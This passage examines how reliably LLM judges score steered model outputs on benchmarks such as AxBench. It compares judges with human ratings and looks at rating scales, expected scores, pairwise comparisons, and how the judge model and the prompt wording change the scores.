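The judge's ratings for instruction relevance averaged 1.71, compared with 1.34 for the human ratings. The judge gave a 0 once, while people gave a 0 22 times. In ten of those 22 cases, the judge gave a 2.

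The human raters also often disagreed with each other. Two people rating the same response chose the same relevance score only 35% of the time, less often than the judge matched a person (53%). Noisy human ratings can make a judge look lenient, because 2 is the highest score and a rater who misjudges an answer that deserves it can only score it too low. The raters may also have looked for an attempt at the task, while the judge looked only for the topic. That would explain how a response like the remark about reading Darwin on the beach could get a 0 from a person and a 2 from the judge.

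### Refusals and missing scores

Instruction-tuned models sometimes decline an instruction because it is vague or makes little sense. When asked to "Tell a secret", the unsteered Qwen3-8B replied, "I don't have secrets to share." The reply mentions secrets, so it could get a 2 under a strict topic rubric.

Macocco and colleagues found that their judge gave such refusals low relevance scores. An automatic measure of the text's similarity to the instruction gave them high scores because they repeat the instruction's words. So the judge doesn't simply reward repeated wording, although it did accept definitions that dwell on the instruction. Refusals may be easier for it to recognise as non-answers.

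Refusals can still distort comparisons with an unsteered model. If the unsteered model declines some prompts and steering makes it answer them, relevance ratings rise even if the steered answers are poor. Counting refusals separately would show whether this had happened.

The judge can also refuse to rate an output. Macocco and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke toxic replies in their experiments on removing toxic language. The judge often returned no relevance score for these, which they attribute to its internal safety guardrails. The toxicity rating worked better, with a score for all 200 outputs in the human check. The judge read only the reply for that rating, so the provocative instructions may have triggered the refusals.

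The harm from missing scores depends on their cause. If certain instructions always trigger a refusal, the same prompts drop out for every method, so the comparison remains fair but covers only the milder prompts. If toxic replies trigger the refusal, scores go missing mostly for methods that failed to remove the toxicity, and those methods' averages then come from their less toxic replies. Reporting the number of missing scores for each method would help distinguish these cases.

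Macocco and colleagues report relevance only for their experiments on adding a concept. They also find that steering removes toxic language better than prompting or fine-tuning, but they report no check that those replies were still relevant to the prompts. A model could score perfectly on toxicity by answering every prompt with a harmless, unrelated remark. Relevance ratings would be hard to interpret here, though, because fully following some of these prompts would mean writing toxic text.

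### How far an answer may wander

A concept and an instruction sometimes fit together easily. In the same study, a model fine-tuned on socks and asked to describe a sound wrote, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The prompt named no particular sound, so the answer could mention a sock and still follow the instruction. It is much harder to fit a picnic into an explanation of natural selection, and every sentence about the picnic takes space from the explanation.

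Even with their open-ended prompts, Macocco and colleagues found that outputs closer to the target concept tended to score lower on relevance. Two of their examples, both apparently about skating, show that a concept can either fit into the requested story or replace it. In the output for "Narrate a journey", travellers pack up beside a lake as the sun sets over the skates. The output for "Narrate a conflict" explains that people can skate in pairs or groups and contains no conflict.

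Some of this straying from the instruction is deliberate. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of prompting. In one, a language model writes a prompt for each concept. The other uses a fixed instruction to include the concept even where it is irrelevant to the question or makes no sense. These are the changes in average scores for Gemma-2-9B-it on English prompts, relative to the unsteered model.

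| Method | Concept | Instruction relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | +1.24 | −0.91 | −0.22 |

The fixed prompt lowered relevance by half a point without lowering fluency. The model's activations were unaltered, so it was presumably digressing because it was following the prompt. A fall in relevance under steering could mean either that the model is damaged or that it is expressing the concept in ways that interfere with the task. ReFT-r1 also lost fluency, which suggests some damage, but the relevance score can't distinguish between the two causes. The fixed prompt's advantage in concept presence also depended on the model. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, it raised concept presence less than the tailored prompt did and still lowered relevance more.

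The rubric determines how much a digression lowers the score. Suppose an answer explains natural selection correctly in two sentences, then describes a picnic for eight more. A judge rating topic might give it a 1 because most of the text is about something else, while a judge rating whether the answer attempts the task could give it a 2. The remark about reading Darwin on the beach would get a higher score from the first judge than from the second. Changing the rubric could therefore change which of two outputs scores higher, even if neither judge made a mistake.

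The AxBench combined score weights instruction relevance and concept presence equally. That may suit a benchmark, but someone steering a customer-service model towards a friendlier tone would probably care much more about whether the response answers the customer's question than about how friendly it sounds.

### Instructions that a program can check

Yang and colleagues use IFEval alongside the relevance judge. IFEval is a 2023 benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. They use its strict score, under which a reply passes only if it meets every such requirement in the prompt. They test 50 concepts with 20 prompts each for every method and strength, and allow up to 1,024 tokens per reply instead of the 128 used for the judge's ratings. They report the IFEval score separately from the combined score.

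A program gives the same verdict every time, and good writing doesn't make that verdict more lenient. It can therefore replace the judge when the goal is to measure whether steering has weakened a model's ability to obey explicit requirements. The relevance judge would miss much of that damage. If a user asked for three bullet points on natural selection and got seven, the judge could still rate the answer highly because it is on topic.

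But three bullet points about a picnic would pass the same check. The carrot loop would meet a minimum length if it went on long enough, and "I can't help with that" satisfies a ban on commas. A program also can't check whether a reply to "Tell a story" is a story. Successful steering may even cause some failures, since a model steered towards references to academic papers will have difficulty avoiding commas.

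IFEval also has its own prompts, so it doesn't measure the outputs that the judge rated for concept and fluency. A method could pass IFEval at a given strength and still give off-topic responses to the AlpacaEval instructions. Researchers could add one checkable requirement to each AlpacaEval instruction and then apply the program and the judge to the same text.

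## Bunched ratings and the choice of scale

Bunching is the crowding of ratings onto one or two values of a scale. For Macocco and colleagues, the judge gave 72% of outputs the top relevance score, so its ratings can't distinguish those outputs by relevance. Bunching lowers kappa and, depending on its cause, can also make two steering methods look equally good when readers would clearly prefer one.

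### Three causes that look the same

If a judge gives all five outputs of a steering method a fluency score of 2, the scale may be too coarse to show the differences between them, the judge may rarely give lower scores, or the outputs may be equally fluent. The ratings alone can't distinguish these causes, so a researcher can have a person rate the same outputs on a finer scale, and then have the judge do the same. The ratings below are invented.

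| Cause | Judge, 0–2 | Person, 0–10 | Same judge, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 10, 9, 8, 10 | 8, 10, 9, 8, 9 |
| Judge avoids low values | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 10, 6, 2, 9 | 8, 9, 8, 8, 9 |
| Outputs are alike | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

A finer scale fixes bunched ratings only when the bunching came from a scale that was too coarse. A judge that rarely gives low ratings will probably bunch them near the top of any scale. If the outputs really are alike, the bunched ratings are correct.

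A coarse rating scale often does little harm to averages. If one method gets a 2 on 60 of its 100 outputs and a 1 on the rest, it averages 1.6. Another method that gets a 2 on 80 of its 100 outputs averages 1.8, so the difference shows even though each rating is crude. The difference disappears when nearly all the outputs of both methods fall within the same step of the scale.

### Bunching in steering studies

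Macocco and colleagues report that fluency "basically saturates to 2" for instruction-tuned models. This is most likely because steering barely changed what these models wrote, so the outputs were alike. The high scores are therefore not evidence that the steering methods preserve fluency when they work.

Ratings can also bunch near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues steered diffusion models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate fluency from 1 to 5. MDLM, one of their two smallest models, averaged only 2.32 without steering, so most of the scale was already out of use. When they steered it towards sports during a limited window of the refinement steps, all 200 outputs got a 2, and average perplexity was 99. When they varied the strength from step to step instead, perplexity fell to 55 but fluency rose only to 2.03. The two sets of outputs probably differed in quality, because perplexity and fluency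 were closely related across settings for this model (Spearman correlation −0.78), although perplexity is generally a poor measure of fluency. The rubric describes a 2 as mostly incoherent text with some recognisable phrases, which is broad enough to cover both sets.

This judge was also less reliable in the middle of the scale. It agreed with people on 55% of the 3s, compared with at least 78% of the scores at either extreme. The 100 outputs were spread evenly over the five scores, so with only about 20 outputs per score, the true rate for the middle score could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Two of the study's authors saw the judge's scores and marked whether they agreed, which tends to raise agreement because people easily accept a doubtful score they have been shown. Even so, the two gave the same verdict on only 66% of the fluency scores before discussing their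 differences.

Some drop in the middle of the scale is unavoidable, because a 3 can be too high or too low, while a 5 can only be too high. On the AxBench scale, 1 is the only middle value, so it has to cover everything from a single clumsy phrase to a barely readable paragraph.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, provides evidence of a judge that rarely gives low ratings. Xu steered models towards explaining things by analogy and had Qwen2.5-72B rate the quality of the analogies from 1 to 5. Fifteen outside raters used the same rubric on answers from three of the models, without knowing which method had produced them. The judge's figures in the table are averages over those three models.

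| Condition | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Steering | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Prompting | 3.80 | 4.07 |

People rated the unsteered answers close to the minimum, as expected for answers without an analogy, but the judge rated them near the middle of the scale. As a result, steering raised the human ratings by 1.84 points and the judge's by only 0.61. The judge rated answers on 300 topics and people rated answers on 30 of them, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

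The judge also agreed less with human raters on the model that steering changed least. The Spearman correlation was 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose combined score rose by 0.15 under steering, and 0.81 for Qwen2.5 14B, whose score rose by 0.81. Xu attributes the weaker correlation to the smaller differences between Llama's outputs. This is plausible because small errors can change the ranking of similar texts. However, Gemma-2-9B's score rose by 0.71, almost as much as Qwen's, and its correlation was only 0.60. With about 30 averaged ratings per model, chance could explain much of this pattern.

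### The formats in use

Steering studies use scales with very different numbers of steps.

| Format | Used by | One step as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Wu and colleagues, Macocco and colleagues | 50% |
| 0–4 | Tan and colleagues, SteerEval | 25% |
| 1–5 | Zhou and colleagues, Xu | 25% |
| 0–100 | Robertson and colleagues | 1% |

A scale from 0 to 10, with steps of 10%, would fall between the last two. More steps allow finer distinctions only if the judge knows what they mean. Robertson and colleagues' coherence rubric describes only the scores 0, 50 and 100, so it is similar to a 0–2 rubric with 98 undefined values in between. It's hard to say what separates a 62 from a 68, and the judge may favour round numbers.

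A judge can also give outputs labels, such as normal, concept-related and corrupted. In the opening example, the plain story would be normal, the carrot story concept-related and the carrot loop corrupted. Labels are easy to count and suit a study of when steering starts to work and when it breaks the text. But they don't show how strongly a text expresses the concept, and a carrot story with two clumsy sentences doesn't clearly fit any of them. Labels can also bunch, and if nearly all the outputs of two methods are concept-related, the counts won't show which method writes better.

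### Which scale agrees best with people

The studies that vary the scale while keeping the texts and judges fixed use ordinary text, so their results may not carry over to steered text. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items once on each of three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They averaged the students' ratings and the models' ratings separately, then measured how closely the two averages agreed, using an intraclass correlation that penalises constant differences between the groups.

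| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and each of the three scales came first on at least one kind of item. With 25 items of each kind, some of these differences are probably noise. The human raters used the same scales as the judges and agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10, so that scale's poor result may be partly due to them. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tests the range of numbers but provides little evidence about the effect of using fewer possible ratings.

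The results show that a judge's rating of a text depends on the scale, even after conversion to a common range. The average intraclass correlation between each judge's converted ratings on the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.74 for chat answers. Fluency and natural integration are closer to the open-ended qualities rated in the chat answers, where ratings shifted more between scales.

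Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested coarseness more directly with ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. They used six small judges on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and helpfulness ratings. Across the 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each range, even 1–3, gave the best agreement with human ratings at least once. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, going from five points to ten raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.14 to 0.18 for translations, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.45 for dialogue and from 0.41 to 0.38 for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower translation correlation on the five-point scale to its coarseness, which compressed the ranking.

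They also chose the range and scoring method for each combination using one set of human ratings, then tested the choice on another. The average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for always using 1–5 and 0.181 for always using 1–10. A pilot test therefore seems better than a fixed rule, though only slightly better than always using 1–10.

These results don't support the idea that adding points to AxBench's scale would be enough to make it more accurate. A test on steered text would need no new human ratings, because Macocco and colleagues already have them for 1,200 outputs. Their judge could rate the same outputs from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 10, which would show whether the extra values separate the texts that people rated 1 from those they rated 2.

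### Taking the expected score

A judge's printed score leaves out how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A researcher can use these probabilities to calculate an expected score in four steps:

1. Run the judge up to the point where it is about to write its score.
2. Read the probabilities of the tokens "0", "1" and "2".
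3. Divide each by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

Suppose the fluency judge produces these probabilities for two outputs.

| Output | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.90 |

For output A, the calculation is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.55. A judge that prints its most probable score would give both outputs a 2, although a 1 was much more probable for A than for the other output. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why judges' scores conflict with their direct comparisons.

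The extra detail seems informative. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had marked the better one. Choosing the better answer by expected score was more accurate than choosing by most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o rating each answer from 1 to 9 without an explanation, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84% to 88%.

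Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and using the expected score gave the correct choice in 72% of those. Since a tie counted as half right, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points. Switching to a scale from 1 to 99 did not eliminate ties. GPT-4o tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B tied on 24%, down from 35%.

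Expected scores help less when the judge writes an explanation before the score, as in AxBench, because the explanation largely determines the score. In the same study, an explanation reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from 10% of the scale to 4%, and the accuracy gain from using expected scores fell from 4 points to 2.3. Macocco and colleagues' format, which puts the score first, suits the method better.

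Some providers of commercial models don't return token probabilities, and others return only some of them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses the same calculation for yes-or-no verdicts, reports that one service returns only the 20 most probable tokens. That is normally enough to cover three scores, but a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 scores, and some models write a number such as 85 as two tokens.

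An expected score of 1.55 is no more accurate than a 2, despite its decimal places, if the judge is wrong about the text. A fluency judge that detects only repetition might give 1.95 to a string of unrelated sentences. The judge's probabilities may also be poor estimates of how people would rate the text. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Very different judgements can also produce the same expected score. A judge that assigns 50% probability to 0 and 50% to 2 gives 1.00, as does one that assigns 100% to 1.

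Expected scores would also make AxBench's combined score penalize loops less, because an expected score is rarely exactly 0. If a carrot loop had expected scores of 2 for concept, 1 for relevance and 0.1 for fluency, its combined score would be 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/0.1), or about 0.26, which is low but not 0.

### Averaging repeated ratings

A researcher who can't see the probabilities can estimate the expected score by having the judge rate the same output many times at temperature 1.0 and averaging the scores. With the probabilities above, each output would need about 15 ratings before the gap between A and B was twice its standard error. Repeating the rating at temperature 0 doesn't help, because the judge should give the same score every time.

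One rating per output is enough when averaging over many outputs. AxBench runs its judge at temperature 1.0, so a method whose outputs all resembled A would average about 1.55, and one whose outputs all resembled B about 1.90. Yang and colleagues run the judge at temperature 0, where both methods would average 2. Averages at temperature 0 can therefore miss a difference that would appear at temperature 1.0.

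Repetition removes only random variation. Averaging over different judges can also remove some of their individual biases, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of their six judges. If the errors are equally large, averaging m judges leaves a share of the error variance equal to

0.78 + (1 − 0.78) / m

For six judges this is about 0.82, so five extra judges remove less than a fifth of the error variance.

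### Comparing two outputs directly

A judge can also compare two outputs directly. To compare steering with prompting, a researcher would give the judge one output from each method, for the same concept and instruction, and ask which is more fluent. The researcher would then repeat the question with the order reversed, because a text's position often affects the judge's choice. If the judge picks the same output both times, that output wins. Otherwise the pair is a tie. The result is the share of pairs each method wins.

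Comparing two texts directly can reveal differences that bunched ratings hide, because the judge doesn't have to place either text on a scale. Whether it works better than rating them separately depends on the judge. When Wang and colleagues used expected scores or their pairwise equivalent without explanations, GPT-4o chose the better chatbot answer 90.5% of the time in direct comparison and 88.0% when it rated each answer separately. Llama 3.1 8B chose the better answer 68.6% of the time in direct comparison and 79.3% with separate ratings. Having it score both answers in a single prompt raised the 68.6% to 76.8%.

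Comparisons also require many more judge calls as the number of methods grows. The 23 methods in Yang and colleagues' study form 253 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders would take 506 calls per instruction for each criterion, while rating each method separately takes 23. Comparing each method only with prompting would take 44.

A win rate doesn't show how large a difference is or whether either text is good. If one method repeats "carrot" 20 times and another repeats it 10 times before stopping, the second might win every fluency comparison. Researchers would need ratings on a fixed scale to see that both methods had failed.

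## How the judge model and the prompt wording change the scores

Many researchers run AxBench's judging prompts on a different model. Robertson and colleagues, who use their own prompts, chose Gemma 3 12B as their judge partly because a model on their own hardware has no usage quota. A new judge can give different scores to the same text even when the scale and formula stay the same.

### Seven versions of an AxBench score

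The studies below all score steered text with AxBench's three ratings or a close adaptation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders steer much better than AxBench suggested.

| Work | Judge | Main difference from AxBench's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Temperature 0, and a concept score of 2 doesn't require a natural fit |
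| Jørgensen and Hansen | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | Short topic labels instead of Neuronpedia descriptions |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo2-32B | Score before explanation |
| Xenos and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Judge only |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Qwen-3.6-27B | Adds a diversity score to the three ratings |
| Castillo and colleagues | gpt-5.6-luna | Relevance means addressing the instruction |

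Jørgensen and Hansen name GPT-4o as the judge when they describe the benchmark, but GPT-4o-mini when they discuss its possible biases. The difference matters because they compare their scores with those Wu and colleagues published. When they reran the sparse-autoencoder and prompting baselines, the results were largely consistent with the published ones, so the judges probably scored that text similarly.

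Fluency scores for prompted text can differ widely across judge models and judge prompts. Prompting doesn't alter activations, so the text should read about as well as the model's usual writing.

| Work | Prompted model | Judge | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appapogu and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.6-27B | 2.00 |
| Castillo and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned for chat | gpt-5.6-luna | 1.22 |
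| *MetaSteer* | Gemma-2-2B | AxBench's original procedure | 1.06 |

The models and concepts also differ, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But it would be odd if the smallest of the three models wrote flawlessly while the other two made noticeable errors in most of their answers.

Combined scores are even harder to compare. For prompting, Xenos and colleagues report 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B, while *MetaSteer* reports 1.32 and 1.24, so the two papers rank the models in opposite order. The papers used different judges and different steering prompts. Xenos and colleagues used a short fixed instruction, and *MetaSteer* followed AxBench, in which a language model writes a prompt for each concept.

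The formula for combining the ratings may affect the scores more than the judge model or the prompt wording does. *MetaSteer*'s combined scores match the harmonic mean of its three average ratings, whereas AxBench combines the ratings for each output and then averages the results. For prompting on Gemma-3-1B, Appapogu and colleagues' average ratings would combine to 1.15, but their score is 0.61 because they combined the ratings output by output.

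### When a shift in level is harmless

If one judge scores every method 0.3 points lower than another judge does, the gaps between methods don't change, so the methods can still be compared as long as all the scores come from one judge. But if the stricter judge takes 0.3 points off prompted text only, a steering method that was 0.2 points behind prompting would be 0.1 points ahead.

Published averages can't show which kind of shift has occurred, because each judge read different text. Identifying the shift requires both judges to rate the same outputs.

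Compared with human raters, a single judge can be strict on one rating and lenient on another. Castillo and colleagues had people label 150 outputs, and gpt-5.6-luna rated instruction relevance more generously than the people did. The averages for concept presence and fluency can be calculated from the counts they publish.

| Rating | People | gpt-5.6-luna | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1.01 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
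| Instruction relevance | 1.34 | 1.71 | +0.37 |
| Fluency | 1.49 | 1.04 | −0.45 |

The difference between the judge's fluency scores and people's also varies from output to output. The judge gave a 1 to 126 of the 150 outputs, and people rated 73 of those a 2, 43 a 1 and 10 a 0. The judge gave a 2 to only 15 outputs, and people gave all of those a 2 as well. Text that most people would call fluent can therefore average close to 1 for fluency with this judge.

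Even a constant shift in one rating can change how methods rank once the three ratings are combined. Suppose two hypothetical methods always produce fluent, relevant text. The first expresses the concept weakly in every output, for a concept score of 1. The second expresses it fully in 78 outputs out of 100 and omits it from the rest.

| | Fluency judge gives a 2 | Fluency judge gives a 1 |
|---|---|---|
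| Weak but dependable | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Strong in 78% of outputs | 1.56 | 1.17 |

Switching to the stricter judge puts the dependable method ahead, even though it lowers both methods' fluency scores by exactly one point. The harmonic mean penalises a low fluency score more heavily when the concept score is high, and an output without the concept scores 0 under either judge.

### Three judges on 88,000 outputs

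The largest direct comparison on steered text is in an appendix by Robertson and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, in addition to Gemma 3 12B, rate answers that Gemma 3 27B had already written for 20 concepts. Each concept had 100 answers for each of 39 combinations of layer and steering strength, plus 500 answers from prompting. All three judges rated the same answers, so every difference in the scores comes from the judges.

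The average concept score differed widely between judges: 59.2 out of 100 from Gemma, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova. The 19-point gap between the highest and lowest would be almost 0.4 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

The correlations compare average scores for the 800 settings, not scores for individual answers.

| Pair of judges | Concept, Pearson | Concept, Spearman | Coherence, Pearson | Coherence, Spearman |
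|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and Nova | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Nova and Gemma | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The correlations are high for concept scores, but the two judges' scores differ by more than a constant shift. With a Pearson correlation of 0.82, even the best straight-line conversion from Nova's scores to Gemma's would leave about a third of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). Each average covers at least 100 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the remaining variance.

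For coherence, the judges' scores have a high Pearson correlation but low Spearman correlations. Robertson and colleagues attribute the low Spearman figures to ties, because many settings score between 90 and 100, and they consider Pearson the more useful summary. Pearson is useful for detecting collapse, since all three judges give incoherent text very low scores, and those extreme cases are enough to produce a correlation of 0.97. But the judges often disagree on the order of the highest-scoring settings, which are the ones a researcher would want to use.

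Robertson and colleagues also checked which setting each judge would have selected, using the product of the concept and coherence scores. All three judges selected the same setting for 9 of the 20 concepts, two agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. The judges agreed far more often than they would have by chance, given 39 settings to choose from. But for 11 of the 20 concepts, the researcher's choice of layer or strength would have depended on which judge they used.

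The best score for each concept was similar across judges, with Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge does not change which concepts count as easy or hard to steer. The rank correlations support this less firmly, at 0.93 between GPT-4.1 mini and Nova but 0.72 and 0.68 for the pairs that include Gemma. Each judge's best score also came from the setting that judge rated highest. A stricter test would choose the setting using one judge's scores and evaluate it with another, which would show how much a researcher loses by choosing with the wrong judge.

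### Disagreement depends on the method

*MetaSteer* had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same outputs, and reports their agreement for each steering method using Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlation. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it falls if one judge scores everything higher than the others. The version of intraclass correlation that *MetaSteer* uses is not affected by such differences.

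That makes the two figures informative as a pair. If alpha is treated as the same measure with level differences included, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from some judges being more generous than others is

1 − (alpha / intraclass correlation)

The last column applies this to six of the seven methods tested on Gemma-2-2B. LoReFT learns an intervention within a small part of the activation space. PCA steers along the direction in which activations for the concept vary most. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as *MetaSteer*'s own method does.

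| Method | Alpha | Intraclass correlation | Share due to level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 2% |
| LoReFT | 0.77 | 0.81 | 5% |
| DiffMean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 | 18% |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 4% |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 35% |

The judges differed in leniency mainly on prompted text and DPO text, and hardly at all on DiffMean text. *MetaSteer* also notes that one judge was more lenient, for example on prompting and DPO. A researcher who switched to that judge would see prompting's scores improve relative to DiffMean's, even though neither method's text had changed.

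*MetaSteer* reports that the three judges still ranked the methods in the same order, so the shifts in scores were too small to close the gaps between these methods. It also suggests that the judges agreed poorly on DPO because DPO may convey concepts more subtly. Judges can easily agree that a text mentions carrots in every sentence, but one may detect a faint tone that another misses.

Like kappa, alpha can also be low because the outputs are all alike. PCA might have a low alpha because it rarely produces the concept, which would leave little real variation for the judges to agree on. Alpha for all methods together is 0.81, higher than for any single method except LoRA, probably because the pooled outputs range from no concept to a strong one.

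In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered models towards personality traits. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the main judge and checked its ratings against those of judge models from other companies.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Researchers have studied prompt wording less carefully than the choice of judge. The best-known wording choice is whether the judge explains its rating before or after giving it. Explaining first worked better for GPT-4o-mini in AxBench, but Macocco and colleagues found that scoring first worked better for OLMo2-32B. Robertson and colleagues tell the judge to reply with only the number. The best order may depend on the judge, so AxBench's format may not produce good ratings with a new model.

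The definitions of the levels also change as prompts pass from one paper to the next. AxBench's fluency prompt excludes coherence with any broader context, but Castillo and colleagues describe their fluency rating as whether the reply is coherent English. Their relevance rating covers whether the reply addresses the instruction, while AxBench's covers only whether it is on topic. These brief descriptions may not match the prompts the judge received, but if they do, the two studies' fluency and relevance scores measure different things under the same names.

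The description of the concept changes what the judge rates. Robertson and colleagues define a self-deprecating model as one that begins or ends most of its answers with apologies for its limitations as an AI. A judge given that definition would rate the text on such apologies. With only the word "self-deprecating", it might also count a joke at the model's own expense.

Jørgensen and Hansen have indirect evidence that concept descriptions affect the scores. They labelled sparse-autoencoder features with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange attach to their posts, such as "baseball", and chose features whose activity matched the tag. Steering scored much higher with these features and tags than with AxBench's Neuronpedia labels. Prompting, which doesn't use the features, also scored much higher with the tags. A simple label is easier for the steered model to follow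 and may also be easier for the judge to recognise.

They argue that the judge can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in concept scores between prompting and feature steering mostly closed. If the judge had only interpreted the labels better, both methods' scores would have risen and the gap would have remained. This is reasonable, but the scale stops at 2, so if prompted text was already near the top, an easier label could have raised only the steered text's scores. Having the judge rate the same outputs twice, once with the short label and once with a longer description of the same topic, would easily settle the question.

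Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave several outputs a concept score of 0 even though their topic was close to the concept label or matched it fully. They suggest adding worked examples to AxBench's prompt, which has none. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students gave some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias towards particular methods.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the order in which the prompt lists the score levels. AxBench's prompts could list 2 first instead of 0, and a judge biased towards the first definition would then give higher scores. A test could put the explanation before or after the score, list the levels in ascending or descending order, and use a short or long concept description. Combining these options gives eight versions of the concept prompt and four each of the fluency and instruction-relevance prompts,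 which don't involve a concept. Running all 16 prompts on the 1,200 outputs that Macocco and colleagues rated by hand would produce 19,200 ratings and cost about $3 with GPT-4o-mini at the prices given earlier.

### Running the same judge twice

Random variation is a much smaller problem for benchmark averages. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, repeated fluency ratings by GPT-4o-mini matched 87.6% of the time. If the other 12.4% differed by one point, the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.25:

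√(0.124 / 2) ≈ 0.25

The random error shrinks to 0.005 when averaged over the 2,500 outputs behind an AxBench score. The gap of almost 0.4 between Gemma and Nova is about 75 times as large. But for a single concept with ten answers, the random error is about 0.08, which can reorder methods with similar scores.

AxBench runs its judge at temperature 1.0, while SteerScope, the evaluation suite from Yang and colleagues, uses temperature 0. Results at temperature 0 are easier to reproduce, but perfect agreement between runs at that setting doesn't show that the ratings are good.

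The two temperatures also produce different averages, because temperature 0 turns a judge's slight lean into a definite score. Yang and colleagues subtract the unsteered model's score, but that doesn't remove the effect, because the judge will usually be more confident about clean unsteered text than about slightly damaged steered text. At temperature 0 both might get a 2, and the results wouldn't show the damage. If the judge leaned slightly towards a 1 for the steered text, temperature 0 would exaggerate the damage.

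SteerScope scores and AxBench scores are therefore not interchangeable, even though both come from GPT-4o-mini.

### One model as writer and judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini judges the outputs and also writes the examples that many of the methods learn from (144 per concept, half of which express it, according to Castillo and colleagues). *MetaSteer* warns that this kind of overlap could bias scores towards behaviour that the model's family favours.

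The bias could come from style, because GPT-4o-mini may give higher ratings to a model that has learned to imitate its writing. LoRA would benefit most, because it trains the model to reproduce the examples. DiffMean uses only the average activations from the examples, so it should pick up less of the style. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from other text, so it would gain little or nothing.

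Models differ in writing style in ways that a method could learn. Before building their training data, Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-5.6-luna answer the same instructions under different concepts, then compared the sparse-autoencoder features that the answers activated. Two answers to one instruction under different concepts shared 18.5% of their 32 strongest features when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them and 28% when gpt-5.6-luna did. The concept changed GPT-4.1-mini's answers more, and a model trained on those answers would presumably learn the same tendency.

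The bias could also come from how GPT-4o-mini interprets vague labels. It interprets a label such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" once when it writes the examples and again when it judges the outputs. If the two interpretations match, methods that learned that interpretation from the examples will score well even where people would interpret the label differently. Prompting could benefit too, because Jørgensen and Hansen, following AxBench's procedure, have GPT-4o-mini write the steering prompts. The steered model writes the answer in its own style, but the prompt it follows reflects GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of the concept.

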